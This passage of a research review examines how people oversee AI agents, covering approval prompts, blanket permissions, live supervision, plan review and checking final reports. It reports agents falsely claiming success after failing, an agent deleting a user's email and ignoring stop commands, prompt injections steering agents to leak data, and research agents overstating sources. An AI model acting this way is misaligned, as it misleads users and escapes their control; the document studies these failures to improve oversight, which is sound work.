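
Users treat plans very differently, refusing 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. A plan describes the whole job in ordinary language, which probably helps users judge it. But they also have more reasons to refuse a plan. It may be safe but not what they wanted, and refusing it is a normal way to ask for changes. The 39% therefore doesn't measure how many dangerous steps users would notice in a plan.

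Self-reports are better evidence of inattention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. That could be because heavy users hear about more incidents and also face more prompts, but it suggests that knowing about the danger isn't enough to keep people reading the prompts.

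### Blanket permissions

Many users eventually stop the prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule allowing certain shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). According to Anthropic, 5% of these rules allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. The second kind is nearly as broad in practice, because a Python program can delete files or send data just as a shell command can.

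Some users switch the approval prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions started with them off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that the user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent acted without an approval prompt. The paper explains that users accept this risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. Incident reports leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong, so these counts don't measure how much riskier it is to work without prompts.

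Switching the prompts off may reduce safety less than it seems to. A tired user who catches 5% of dangerous commands, for example, still lets 95% through. A blanket permission is dangerous because it persists. Someone clicks "don't ask again" during a harmless task, and months later the rule still applies when the agent is working with more sensitive files or reading text from strangers. For this reason, Anthropic suspends the broadest of these rules whenever its automated reviewer is running. Otherwise, the commands that could do the most damage would bypass the reviewer.

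### Rules that the user sets beforehand

Before the agent starts work, a user could instead decide what it may do. In the insurance task, one rule might be that the agent must never send email.

Typing a rule into the chat isn't enough, because it only adds a sentence to the text the model processes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told her agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. For a rule to be dependable, the harness has to enforce it, because the harness can block a request whatever the model produces.

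The harness then has to recognise which requests the rule covers, which can be hard because tools come from many developers and have technical names. Yan built a program that used a language model to sort tools into categories such as sending, spending and deleting. In a simulation with a "never" rule for each category, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped, and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

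Yan then tested whether such rules help people with no software background. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. Yan had sorted the actions into categories by hand, so the program's mistakes couldn't affect the results. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were needed for what the user had asked, such as booking a ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

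Participants used one of three systems:

- With per-action approval, 34 people allowed or denied every action.
- With automated review, a model allowed eight of the necessary actions and sent the other ten actions to the user. These included all seven cases of overreach, so the 44 people in this group still had to do all the blocking themselves.
- With their own rules, 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

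| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts that users approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

(The 39.6% is calculated from Yan's counts.) People who set their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked less than the automated review group, but that difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them.

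The main reason is that participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which just brings the permission prompt back. They set 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Of the 245 overreach actions that this group faced, 199 led to a prompt, and users approved 133 of those. "Allow" rules let another 15 through, and "never" rules blocked 31.

This doesn't explain why people approved so many of the prompts they saw. Selection could explain part of the difference. Someone who sets "never" for private information won't see a prompt about private messages, so the 66.8% leaves out the most cautious decisions. But selection can't explain all of it, because the 20.1-point gap covers all seven actions, including those that "never" rules blocked. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's data can't show whether it did.

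Participants also changed their minds. Before the task, Yan asked them how the assistant should handle several similar actions. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" for such an action but set an "ask" rule and later saw the prompt. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases.

"Never" rules worked well when the task needed nothing in the banned category. Nothing in the simulated day required private information, so the ten people who ruled it out blocked 20 overreach actions and no necessary ones. If the other 25 had done the same, they would have stopped another 36, about a quarter of all the overreach that got through in their group. In the other three categories, which mixed necessary actions with overreach, six "never" rules blocked 11 overreach actions but also 11 necessary ones. (These figures are also calculated from Yan's counts.) A ban on sending email suits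 the insurance task because the user only wants a draft, but a ban on sharing personal data would stop the agent from getting any quotes.

Yan suggests narrower rules for the mixed cases. For example, an agent could message people the user has already approved but ask before contacting anyone new.

The study has some weaknesses. Participants risked no money or data of their own. Yan added some people to the rules group later without random assignment, although the result was similar among the 94 who had joined before that. The three systems also differed in several ways, so the study can't isolate the effect of letting users write the rules.

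Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control. This matters for trust calibration because people who set their own rules felt no less in control than the others, even though they blocked the least.

### Why the catch rates differ so much

When approving actions one at a time, Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while Yan's participants blocked 59.6% of overreach. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a third experiment that helps explain the gap. Eighty volunteers each made 12 approval decisions, half of them about unsafe actions, and the researchers varied how much the approval prompt showed.

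| Study and form of prompt | Bad requests | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: shell command | one swapped in per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues: short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan: plain sentence with details | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues: user's instruction and the consequence | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

The wording matters. Yan's participants read sentences such as "Read your private messages", which anyone can judge, while Anthropic's testers had to work out what a shell command would do.

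Even a clear prompt can leave out what makes an action harmful. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An injection gets the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks the user to approve sending that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks normal, so the request seems fine unless the user knows what happened earlier. The same could happen in the insurance task, where "Submit the quote form?" sounds harmless but an earlier step may have copied the policy number into the form.

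When the prompt gave a short description of the next action, the volunteers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. They approved 43.3% when it added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient, and 32.5% when it also included the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The last version contained the same facts as the log but stated the consequence directly, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. With that version they approved 24.2%, although with 20 people per version the improvement over the log could be due to chance.

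The extra information roughly doubled the time a typical decision took, from 16 seconds with the short description to 33 seconds with the consequence. At 33 seconds each, 50 prompts would take nearly half an hour. The volunteers also approved slightly fewer of the harmless requests, 85.8% instead of 91.7%.

The share of bad requests probably matters too, but nobody has isolated its effect on agent prompts. When half the requests are unsafe, people soon learn that refusing is part of the job. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk once violations are rare, as they are in real use. But Yan's results suggest that the effect is not simple. Overreach made up seven out of every ten prompts under automated review and seven out of 18 under per-action approval, yet people in the automated review group didn't refuse more of it. Filtering out harmless prompts may not be enough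 to make people suspicious of the rest, at least if nobody tells them why those prompts remain.

Most of the gap must have a cause other than session length. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, while some of Anthropic's testers had answered 50 or more before they saw the dangerous command. But the testers who saw it early in a session still caught it only about 17% of the time.

Preparation is a likely reason for the difference. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant". Minutes earlier, they had answered questions about nearly the same situations, including whether the assistant should read private messages that they hadn't asked it to touch. Anthropic's testers were there to work on code, and the prompts interrupted them, as usually happens to real users.

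The two studies also count different things as failures. Almost nobody would knowingly approve a clearly dangerous command, but a sensible person might accept some of the overreach in Yan's study. Under per-action approval, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight, and they may have thought it was a good idea. Only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. Excluding the airport call, the group blocked about 68% of overreach.

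The prompts in the insurance task would be few and fairly easy to read, like Yan's. But the user would be busy with something else and would rarely see a harmful request, which is closer to Anthropic's test. No experiment has combined these conditions, so the catch rate could plausibly fall anywhere between 13.6% and 59.6%. The rate would probably be near the low end for a policy number hidden in a form, because the prompt may not show the number.

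## Watching the agent work and reviewing its plan

A permission prompt appears only when the harness recognises a type of action that needs approval. A user who watches the agent can step in at any moment, and one who reviews its plan sees the whole job before it starts. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats plan previews and pause or takeover buttons as separate mechanisms, because a preview comes before anything consequential happens, while the buttons let a person correct the agent as the pages in front of it change.

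In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who both planned jobs with their agents and monitored the agents in real time. The developers also restricted the agents beforehand and reviewed the finished work.

### Live supervision in current products

Operator, a browsing agent that OpenAI released in early 2025 and later merged into ChatGPT agent, showed its plan as running text on one side of the screen and the browser it was controlling on the other. Many agents still use this layout. The user could pause Operator, take over the browser and hand control back.

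When OpenAI launched its browser, it said in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* that the agent would pause on sensitive sites, such as bank websites, to make sure the user was watching.

Atlas no longer exists as a separate product. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* (2026) gave 9 August 2026 as the day the browser would stop working. Engadget's *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* (2026) reports that its functions moved to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. But James Sun of OpenAI ruled out a one-to-one copy of Atlas, according to BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2026). It is unclear whether the pause on banking sites survived.

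In September 2026, OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* still listed a "watch mode" that requires supervision on certain sites. But a help page can't show how many people stay and watch. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) says that public documentation can reveal that a control exists, but not that people understand or use it.

Microsoft's prerelease documentation for its computer-using agents describes an alternative in which the customer names a person for the agent to contact when it needs confirmation or more information. This saves hours of watching, but it works only if the agent recognises that it needs help. An agent that has mistaken an injected instruction for its user's wishes may not ask for help.

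### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people protect themselves from dark patterns when they watch an agent do a task instead of doing it themselves. The researchers built 16 websites in the style of well-known shops, social networks and video services, and put one dark pattern in each. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator doing the other eight. Nobody told them the study was about dark patterns. They could pause or skip a recording. Letting it run counted as approving what the agent did, and skipping it counted as disagreeing.

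Watching raised the share of people who avoided the trap on 10 of the 16 patterns. It made no difference on four that everybody avoided anyway, and it lowered the share on two. Tang and colleagues report a benefit on 14 patterns, which is correct only if the four ties count as benefits. The table shows the five patterns people fell for most often when they worked alone, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

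| Dark pattern | Avoided it alone | Avoided it while supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Bad defaults | 33.3% (4 of 12) | 80.0% (8 of 10) |
| Trick questions | 45.5% (5 of 11) | 81.8% (9 of 11) |
| Forced disclosure | 25.0% (3 of 12) | 50.0% (5 of 10) |
| Hidden information | 20.0% (2 of 10) | 33.3% (4 of 12) |
| Forced registration | 40.0% (4 of 10) | 25.0% (3 of 12) |

The groups are so small that one or two people can change a row a lot. The largest improvement in the study was on bad defaults. If supervision made no difference, an improvement at least as large as that would appear by chance about 4% of the time (by Fisher's exact test), and one such result among 16 patterns is not surprising. The changes for hidden information and forced registration could easily be noise.

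These five rows are also the most informative about supervision. In an earlier phase of the study, when nobody was watching Operator, it got past the other 11 dark patterns without help but stopped on these five and handed the decision to the user. Supervisors' nearly perfect scores on the other 11 are therefore probably due largely to the agent. On these five, supervisors avoided the trap in 29 of 55 cases (53%), compared with 18 of 55 (33%) for people working alone.

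Much of that improvement seems to have come from people stopping the agent as soon as it did something they didn't expect, such as accepting the terms and conditions without scrolling through them. They didn't need to find the trick, or even know that there was one. People filling in a form alone don't get this warning, because their own clicks don't surprise them.

But the study's design favored this habit. All 16 websites contained a dark pattern, so stopping was never a mistake, and a supervisor who rejected every recording would have scored 100%. Participants also lost nothing by skipping a task. In the insurance task, a user who stops the agent at every surprise may well stay safe but get no insurance comparison. The study can't show how often these supervisors would have interrupted an agent on a site without dark patterns.

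Watching also narrowed people's attention to the path the agent took, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. Participants said they noticed no dark pattern in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did alone. One said that the agent had picked a product and that they "did not even see other ones". Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then went back to the site and realised they might be too small. Two people looked only at the tab the agent had opened, although the alternatives were in other tabs.

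This could explain why hidden information remained such a problem. A supervisor may well spot a ticked box next to the button the agent is about to press. Information that the site has disguised as unimportant is easier to miss, and the supervisor has no reason to look for it if the agent passes over it. Forced registration misleads visitors into thinking they need an account. Several participants saw creating an account as normal, so they noticed nothing surprising to react to when an agent started to do it.

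The split screen also made the agent harder to monitor. Eight participants described switching between the agent's text and the browser, and they often missed actions because the display changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One assumed it had bought the cheapest product but wasn't sure. While participants were working out what the agent was doing, they weren't examining the website.

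Operator is an old agent, and newer ones may fall for different tricks or ask for help at different moments. The recordings also left out the long waits of a real session. Someone watching a live agent for 15 minutes, with a phone within reach, will probably catch less than a paid participant watching a short video.

### Why people miss the fine print

A person watching an agent can only catch what they would recognise as a problem. *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this, although its participants did the tasks themselves and did not supervise agents. The researchers took 39 tasks from 19 real websites, such as those of airlines, car rental firms and health services, and made six manipulated versions of each, for 234 pages. Six agents worked through all the pages. Thirty-nine people each did six tasks, one with each type of manipulation.

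In one type, a privacy policy popped up before the visitor could finish. Its text contained instructions meant for an agent and plausible reasons for collecting data unrelated to the task. Of the 39 people, 38 accepted the policy, and 35 also entered sensitive details the task didn't require (calculated from the published rate of 89.74%).

The agents did somewhat better. The manipulation worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 74.36% of the time, on GPT-4o 66.67% and on Operator 17.95%. But Operator's caution also meant that it completed only between a quarter and half of the tasks, depending on the manipulation. All three models date from early 2025 or before.

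People and agents failed for nearly opposite reasons. Chen and colleagues attribute the human failures to inattention, trust and habituation to legal notices. People look at buttons and skim long documents. The agents processed the whole policy and gave the lines people would skip as much weight as the rest of the page. So a supervisor will probably miss the text most likely to mislead the agent. If the agent clicks "Accept" on an insurer's privacy policy, the click looks routine to its user, who has done the same hundreds of times.

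Even without fine print to justify the request, 74.36% of people filled in fields that asked for something irrelevant, such as a credit score when booking a flight. The real-life rate may be lower, because the personal data belonged to an invented character and people had to pass a trial task to enter the study. The task was to type in that character's booking number, which may have taught them that their job was to fill in boxes. However, the researchers had explicitly told them to avoid privacy violations.

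Chen and colleagues give two conflicting figures, 35.9% and 76.9%, for the share of people who kept paid subscriptions that the site had preselected. The agents kept them between 74% and 100% of the time. If the lower human figure is right, a supervisor could add a lot of protection against bad defaults, which would fit the results of Tang and colleagues. If the higher one is right, people would be about as likely to keep the subscriptions as Operator, the most resistant agent, was.

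### Stopping the agent in time

A supervisor who notices a problem still has to stop the agent before it does damage. The safety researcher whose agent began deleting her email noticed and told it to stop, but it kept going. Yan concludes from her case that human intervention may come too late once an agent is running on its own.

If an agent takes *r* actions per second and its user needs *t* seconds to notice a problem, decide what to do and stop the agent, it takes about *r* × *t* actions in the meantime. For example, if an agent deletes two emails a second through a direct connection to the mailbox, a user who takes 15 seconds to stop it loses 30 emails, and 15 seconds is quick for someone who wasn't expecting trouble. If the agent ignores a request to stop, *t* extends until the user shuts it down some other way.

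Her case also shows that telling an agent to stop may not stop it. Her typed message had no more force than the rule she had given the agent at the start, whereas a stop button in the harness can cut off its access to the mailbox. *When Agents Act Unwatched* lists a "stopping effect" as a requirement for oversight while an agent is running, and a chat message doesn't guarantee one. One incident can't show how often agents ignore such messages, but it shows that users shouldn't rely on them.

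Agents that click through web pages are much slower, so a person often has several seconds to react to each step. But reacting after a step is too late if that step does all the harm, as when the agent sends an email or a payment. The harness has to hold such actions until the user decides, which brings back the permission prompt.

A primer on overseeing agents, listed by the Social Science Research Council and based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes the same difficulty in professional work. Agents act quickly and across several systems, so a small mistake can spread before anyone responds. The primer concludes that people can intervene in time only if they know what the agent can do, can see what it is doing and have real control over it.

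Reacting in time also takes constant attention, and people delegate tasks to avoid that. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, several software practitioners said they skipped the reasoning their agents displayed because there was too much of it. One felt that following an agent too closely turned a person who benefits from AI into "more of a maintainer of AI".

### What reviewing a plan prevents

A plan asks for attention only once, at a moment when nothing is moving. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four ways of overseeing an agent, some of them built around a plan, with 48 people on live websites. The four strategies differed in how they divided the work between user and agent and in how closely they involved the user. (Chaoran Chen of the University of Notre Dame and several colleagues worked on this study as well as on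 the fine-print and dark-pattern studies, so the three aren't fully independent.)

The researchers measured separately how often the agent did something problematic and how often users managed to intervene once the problem was visible. The oversight strategy had a more reliable effect on the agent's behavior than on users' interventions. Agents took problematic actions less often with plan-based strategies, but users were not correspondingly better at stopping the ones that still occurred.

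In the formula for remaining risk, *p* × (1 − *c*), a plan mainly lowers *p*, the chance that harm arises, while watching is supposed to raise *c*, the catch rate. For example, suppose that an agent would do something harmful in 10 of 100 tasks and that a watching user stops 30% of those actions. Seven harms get through. If a plan review cuts the ten to five, only 3.5 get through on average, even though the user is no better at watching. To reach the same result by watching alone, the user would have to raise the catch rate from 30% to 65%. (These numbers are invented, and serve only to show why prevention can matter more.)

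Plans prevented more problems than they helped to correct, probably in part because many problems begin with an instruction that leaves too much open, and a plan is a good place to notice that. In the insurance task, the plan might read "fill in each insurer's quote form using the details in the policy". The user can answer that the agent should use only the postcode and the year of construction, or should use only published prices and leave the forms alone. If the agent follows the corrected plan, it never reaches the risky step, so nobody has to catch it. Claude Code's users refuse 39% of the plans it presents, which suggests that users are willing to make such corrections.

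An approved plan helps users much less once the agent is at work. According to Chen and colleagues, intervention depended partly on whether people could recognise that a risky moment called for judgement. A plan with the line "request a quote" doesn't show which of perhaps forty clicks will send the policy number. The problems that remain after a review may also be harder to spot than the ones it removed, so the success rate of interventions could stay flat even if users had become more alert.

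A plan also can't reveal an injection on a page that the agent hasn't read yet. In principle, the user could treat the plan as a list of expected actions and stop the agent when it does anything else. Stopping at surprises worked well against dark patterns, and a plan makes surprises easier to define. But the user has to keep watching, and the modest gains in intervention suggest that using a plan this way gives people only limited help.

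More involvement wasn't better in itself. Chen and colleagues found no strategy that people rated best on every measure, and they conclude that oversight has to alert users to decisive moments early enough for them to act. Involving people can also help an agent finish its work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several systems that perform better when a person takes part than when the agent works alone.

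### Harmless steps that add up to a harmful result

A plan covers the whole job but is written before the facts are known, while a permission prompt comes once they are known but usually covers only one step. Hossain and colleagues try to address this with "consequence-oriented approval", in which the prompt describes what the next action would cause, given everything the agent has already done.

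They distinguish local violations, which are visible in the request itself, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, from cumulative violations, which are visible only to someone who connects the request with earlier steps. The violation in their auditor example is cumulative because the request doesn't show that the agent built the file from raw invoices. A user who carefully checks each request by itself will approve every step of that job.

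Their system, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, keeps its own record of where everything came from. A recorder logs the tool calls that the agent really makes and ignores the agent's description of them. Whenever the agent writes a new file, the ledger gives that file all the origins of the material that went into it. If *L*(*z*) is the set of origins of an item *z*, and the agent makes a new item *z*′ from *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, then:

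*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

The symbol ⊇ means that the set on the left contains at least everything in the set on the right, so no sensitive origin drops out. This rule is deliberately cautious. Even a file of harmless totals has the raw invoices among its origins, so the monitor must consider how the agent derived the totals as well as where they came from.

Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the expected effect with the restrictions the user set. It can classify the action as allowed, as a violation, or as unknown if the record has gaps. The prompt shows the person the original restriction word for word, the exact action, and a sentence about the combined effect with links to the events behind it. It leaves the person to judge whether the action is a violation.

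In the experiment with 80 volunteers, people approved fewer unsafe requests with this prompt than with a full log of the same facts. The statistically adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points in favour of the prompt to 3.8 points against it, so the result is promising but far from settled. A typical decision also took about five seconds less than with the log.

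The advantage disappeared in the most complex cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three files and ended up in a fourth. Volunteers also rated the new prompt's workload at 43.0, about the same as the full log's, compared with 27.3 for a short description of the action.

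All of this assumes that the monitor detects the violation, because users are not prompted about those it misses. Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor without people. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so a user would have had no warning about the other 13. When they let it block actions by itself, including those it classified as unknown, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, and the agent completed slightly fewer of its harmless tasks.

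The ledger also needs a stated restriction to check the action against. If the user in the insurance task had written "don't give anyone my policy number", the ledger could have traced the number from the policy document to the quote form and shown this in the prompt. But the user asked only for a comparison and a draft, and didn't say what the agent should keep private.

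## Checking the finished report or draft

Users can reasonably wait until the end to check an agent's research or drafting. A wrong premium in an insurance comparison does no harm until the user buys a policy because of it, and the finished text is much shorter than the pages the agent read to produce it. People also want to do something else while a slow agent works. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a Microsoft Research paper from February 2026, reports three small studies of how people check an agent's work. In one, eight of the 12 participants wanted to leave the agent running and come back later, and nine expected to use it mainly for gathering information.

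How much a final check finds depends on how visible the error is.

| Error | In the insurance task | What it takes to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | The excess is £500, but the comparison gives £250 | Opening the source and finding the number |
| Citation that doesn't support its claim | The linked page discusses flood cover but never promises it | Opening the source and reading the passage |
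| Missing source | A cheaper fourth insurer never appears | Searching independently |
| Slant | The recommendation rests on one review that an insurer paid for | Asking who wrote the source and whether others agree |

### The agent's own report of success

An agent usually ends with a message that it has finished the task. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable that message is by running an agent on 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark that scores what the agent achieved. The agent fully solved 290 tasks, and its average score was above the human reference. But it claimed success in 64 of its 71 failures, and in 61 of those it mentioned no obstacle. Of the other seven failures, six ran out of steps and a content filter stopped one. The agent had a command for reporting failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls.

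The user could learn almost nothing from the agent's claim of success. The agent succeeded on 80.3% of all tasks and on 80.7% of those where it claimed success. It made the claim after 92% of its successes and 90% of its failures (calculated from the published counts).

These results come from one agent built on one model, Qwen3.7-plus, and Kumar and colleagues found no evidence that it was strategically deceiving anyone. The agent failed to report trouble once it had started work, but it was better at recognising impossible tasks beforehand. It correctly declined 20 out of 27 of them and never declined a possible one.

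The agent's working notes were more revealing than its final message. Phrases such as "not working" or "going in circles" appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones. In one failed run, the agent wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, then reported it as done. Failed runs were 2.4 times longer, which explains part of the difference in wording. In a random pair of one failed and one successful run, the failed run had more text about 80% of the time. A user who can't read the notes can still check a result more carefully when the run took unusually long.

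*SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, describes a similar case with Claude Opus 4.6. While processing an expense claim, the agent noticed that a bill had the wrong date and planned to correct it. It later claimed success, but the task failed the benchmark's final check.

### How well people check a finished answer

In the first of the Microsoft studies, 12 employees of a large technology firm ran three tasks at once with Magentic-UI, a research agent that shows its plan, its steps and screenshots of the pages it visits. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. Leaving out runs that hit technical problems or ran out of time, these are the results for person and agent together:

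| Task | Attempts that ended wrong |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in the cart | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The aquarium task looks the simplest to check, because the answer is a single number. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none arrived at the right answer. Only two people realised that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. One happened to be watching at that moment, and the agent had asked the other. In the recipe task, the agent usually failed to scroll to the section with the missing recipes.

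These rates show that a person can take part in a task from start to finish and still accept a wrong result. The sample is tiny and the agent is old, so the rates don't predict how often a current product fails.

The last of the three studies tested whether a better display would help. Twelve new participants judged finished answers, half of them wrong, and could use a browser to check them. They saw Magentic-UI's usual log for some answers and a redesigned version for others, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each to the evidence.

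The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in units of how much individual results vary:

*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

*M*₁ and *M*₂ are the averages with the new and the old display, *s* is the standard deviation (the typical spread), and *J* is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by a standard deviation of about 62 and multiplying by *J* gives −0.65.

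| Measure | Old display | New display | Hedges' *g* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Correct judgements overall | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The intervals are wide, and the one for time includes zero. Counts worked out from the published averages make the accuracy result look even weaker. Participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with the old display and the same number with the new one. The small gain came from two correct answers that people had wrongly rejected with the old display. These participants had only to check answers and spent an average of almost four minutes on each, so someone who just glances at a comparison will probably do worse.

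Meanwhile, the people who missed an error became more confident. The new display's green ticks, which marked requirements as met, may have caused this. The researchers added the ticks by hand based on the agent's own account, so requirements that the agent had wrongly recorded as met also got a tick.

### Why a reasonable process misleads

Participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's steps seemed logical. The middle study compared three ways of summarising a finished task, and it suggests that emphasising the steps leads people to accept more wrong answers. People recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. However, each summary was tested on different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

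A right and a wrong answer to the aquarium question can have the same outline: find the price of a pass, find the daily prices, multiply by four visits and subtract. The wrong answer's error is inside one step, where the agent guessed a price it couldn't find, so a reader can't tell the two answers apart from their outlines.

The outline does reveal missing steps. One participant found an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had children, which the task required. But most participants in the final study checked what was easiest to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and some missed an error elsewhere. In the insurance task, a user might confirm that three monthly premiums were correctly converted to yearly totals but miss that one of them is for a different level of cover.

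### How often citations support the claim

A research report with links seems easier to check than a log of clicks. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions and checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence citing it.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
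|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a link and sees a page on the right subject has confirmed only that the link works and the page is relevant, which are nearly always true. To check whether the page supports the report's claim, the reader has to read it.

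The low figures in the last column partly reflect strict scoring. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the page may have been cited for only some of them. They also failed any claim that the page left uncertain. They used another model to judge the claims, after calibrating it on 50 to 100 of its judgements. Other tests give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The same paper found that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses were fabricated, though an invented address is easy to spot once someone clicks on it.

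More searching made citations less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches and page visits, from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the cited pages were still relevant about as often as before. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine many passages. A long report with many sources can therefore look more thorough even when a smaller share of its claims is supported.

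### Conclusions stronger than their sources

Newer models still overstate what they found. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, studied "smoothing", where an agent turns mixed or limited evidence into a firm conclusion. For each main conclusion in a report, one model searched the cited documents for support and another searched for evidence against it or limits on it. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading).

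The researchers count a conclusion as materially smoothed if it scores 3 or more. Depending on the set of questions, 25% to 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions met that threshold, compared with 45% to 54% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 85% to 93% of Gemini Deep Research's. The judge seems somewhat harsh, since a human annotator agreed with it on only 62% of the claims it had flagged at this level, but the problem is still clearly common.

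A user can check each citation carefully and still miss smoothing. Suppose one page shows that an insurer settles small claims quickly, and the report concludes that it "settles claims quickly". The page supports part of the sentence, so a hurried reader will accept it. Singha Roy and colleagues repeatedly found dropped limits like this, along with final-sounding words such as "the best approach" and conclusions that combined findings nobody had tested together. They also noticed more smoothing when the question asked which of two options was better. The insurance task is a comparison too, so its user should check the sentence that names the best policy particularly carefully.

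One cause is that agents often cite pages they haven't opened. In one set of reports, GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on what the search tool returned. For Luna, this was typically a snippet of about 600 characters, so the model didn't see any exceptions further down the page.

A user can reduce this smoothing before the agent writes the report. When the researchers gave both models the full text of the documents their reports had cited and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, the share of materially smoothed conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either measure alone helped much less. In the insurance task, the user could download the three policy documents, attach them, and ask the agent to state the conditions and exceptions behind each conclusion.

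### How often readers open the sources

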